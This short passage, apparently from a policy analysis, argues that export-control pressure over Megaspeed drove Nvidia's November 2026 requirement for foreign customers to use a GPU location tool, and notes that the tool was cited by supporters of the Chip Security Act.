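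Policy pressure is the more likely explanation for the November 2026 requirement. Nvidia announced the requirement under pressure over Megaspeed, and there is no sign that foreign neoclouds had asked for one. Without export controls, Nvidia would probably still have built a tool for monitoring GPUs, and might have added a location feature to deter theft, but it would have had little reason to make foreign customers use the tool.

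The product also influenced the policy. Nvidia may have hoped that an optional tool would make a law unnecessary, but supporters of the Chip Security Act cited the company's own words as evidence that location checks were feasible.
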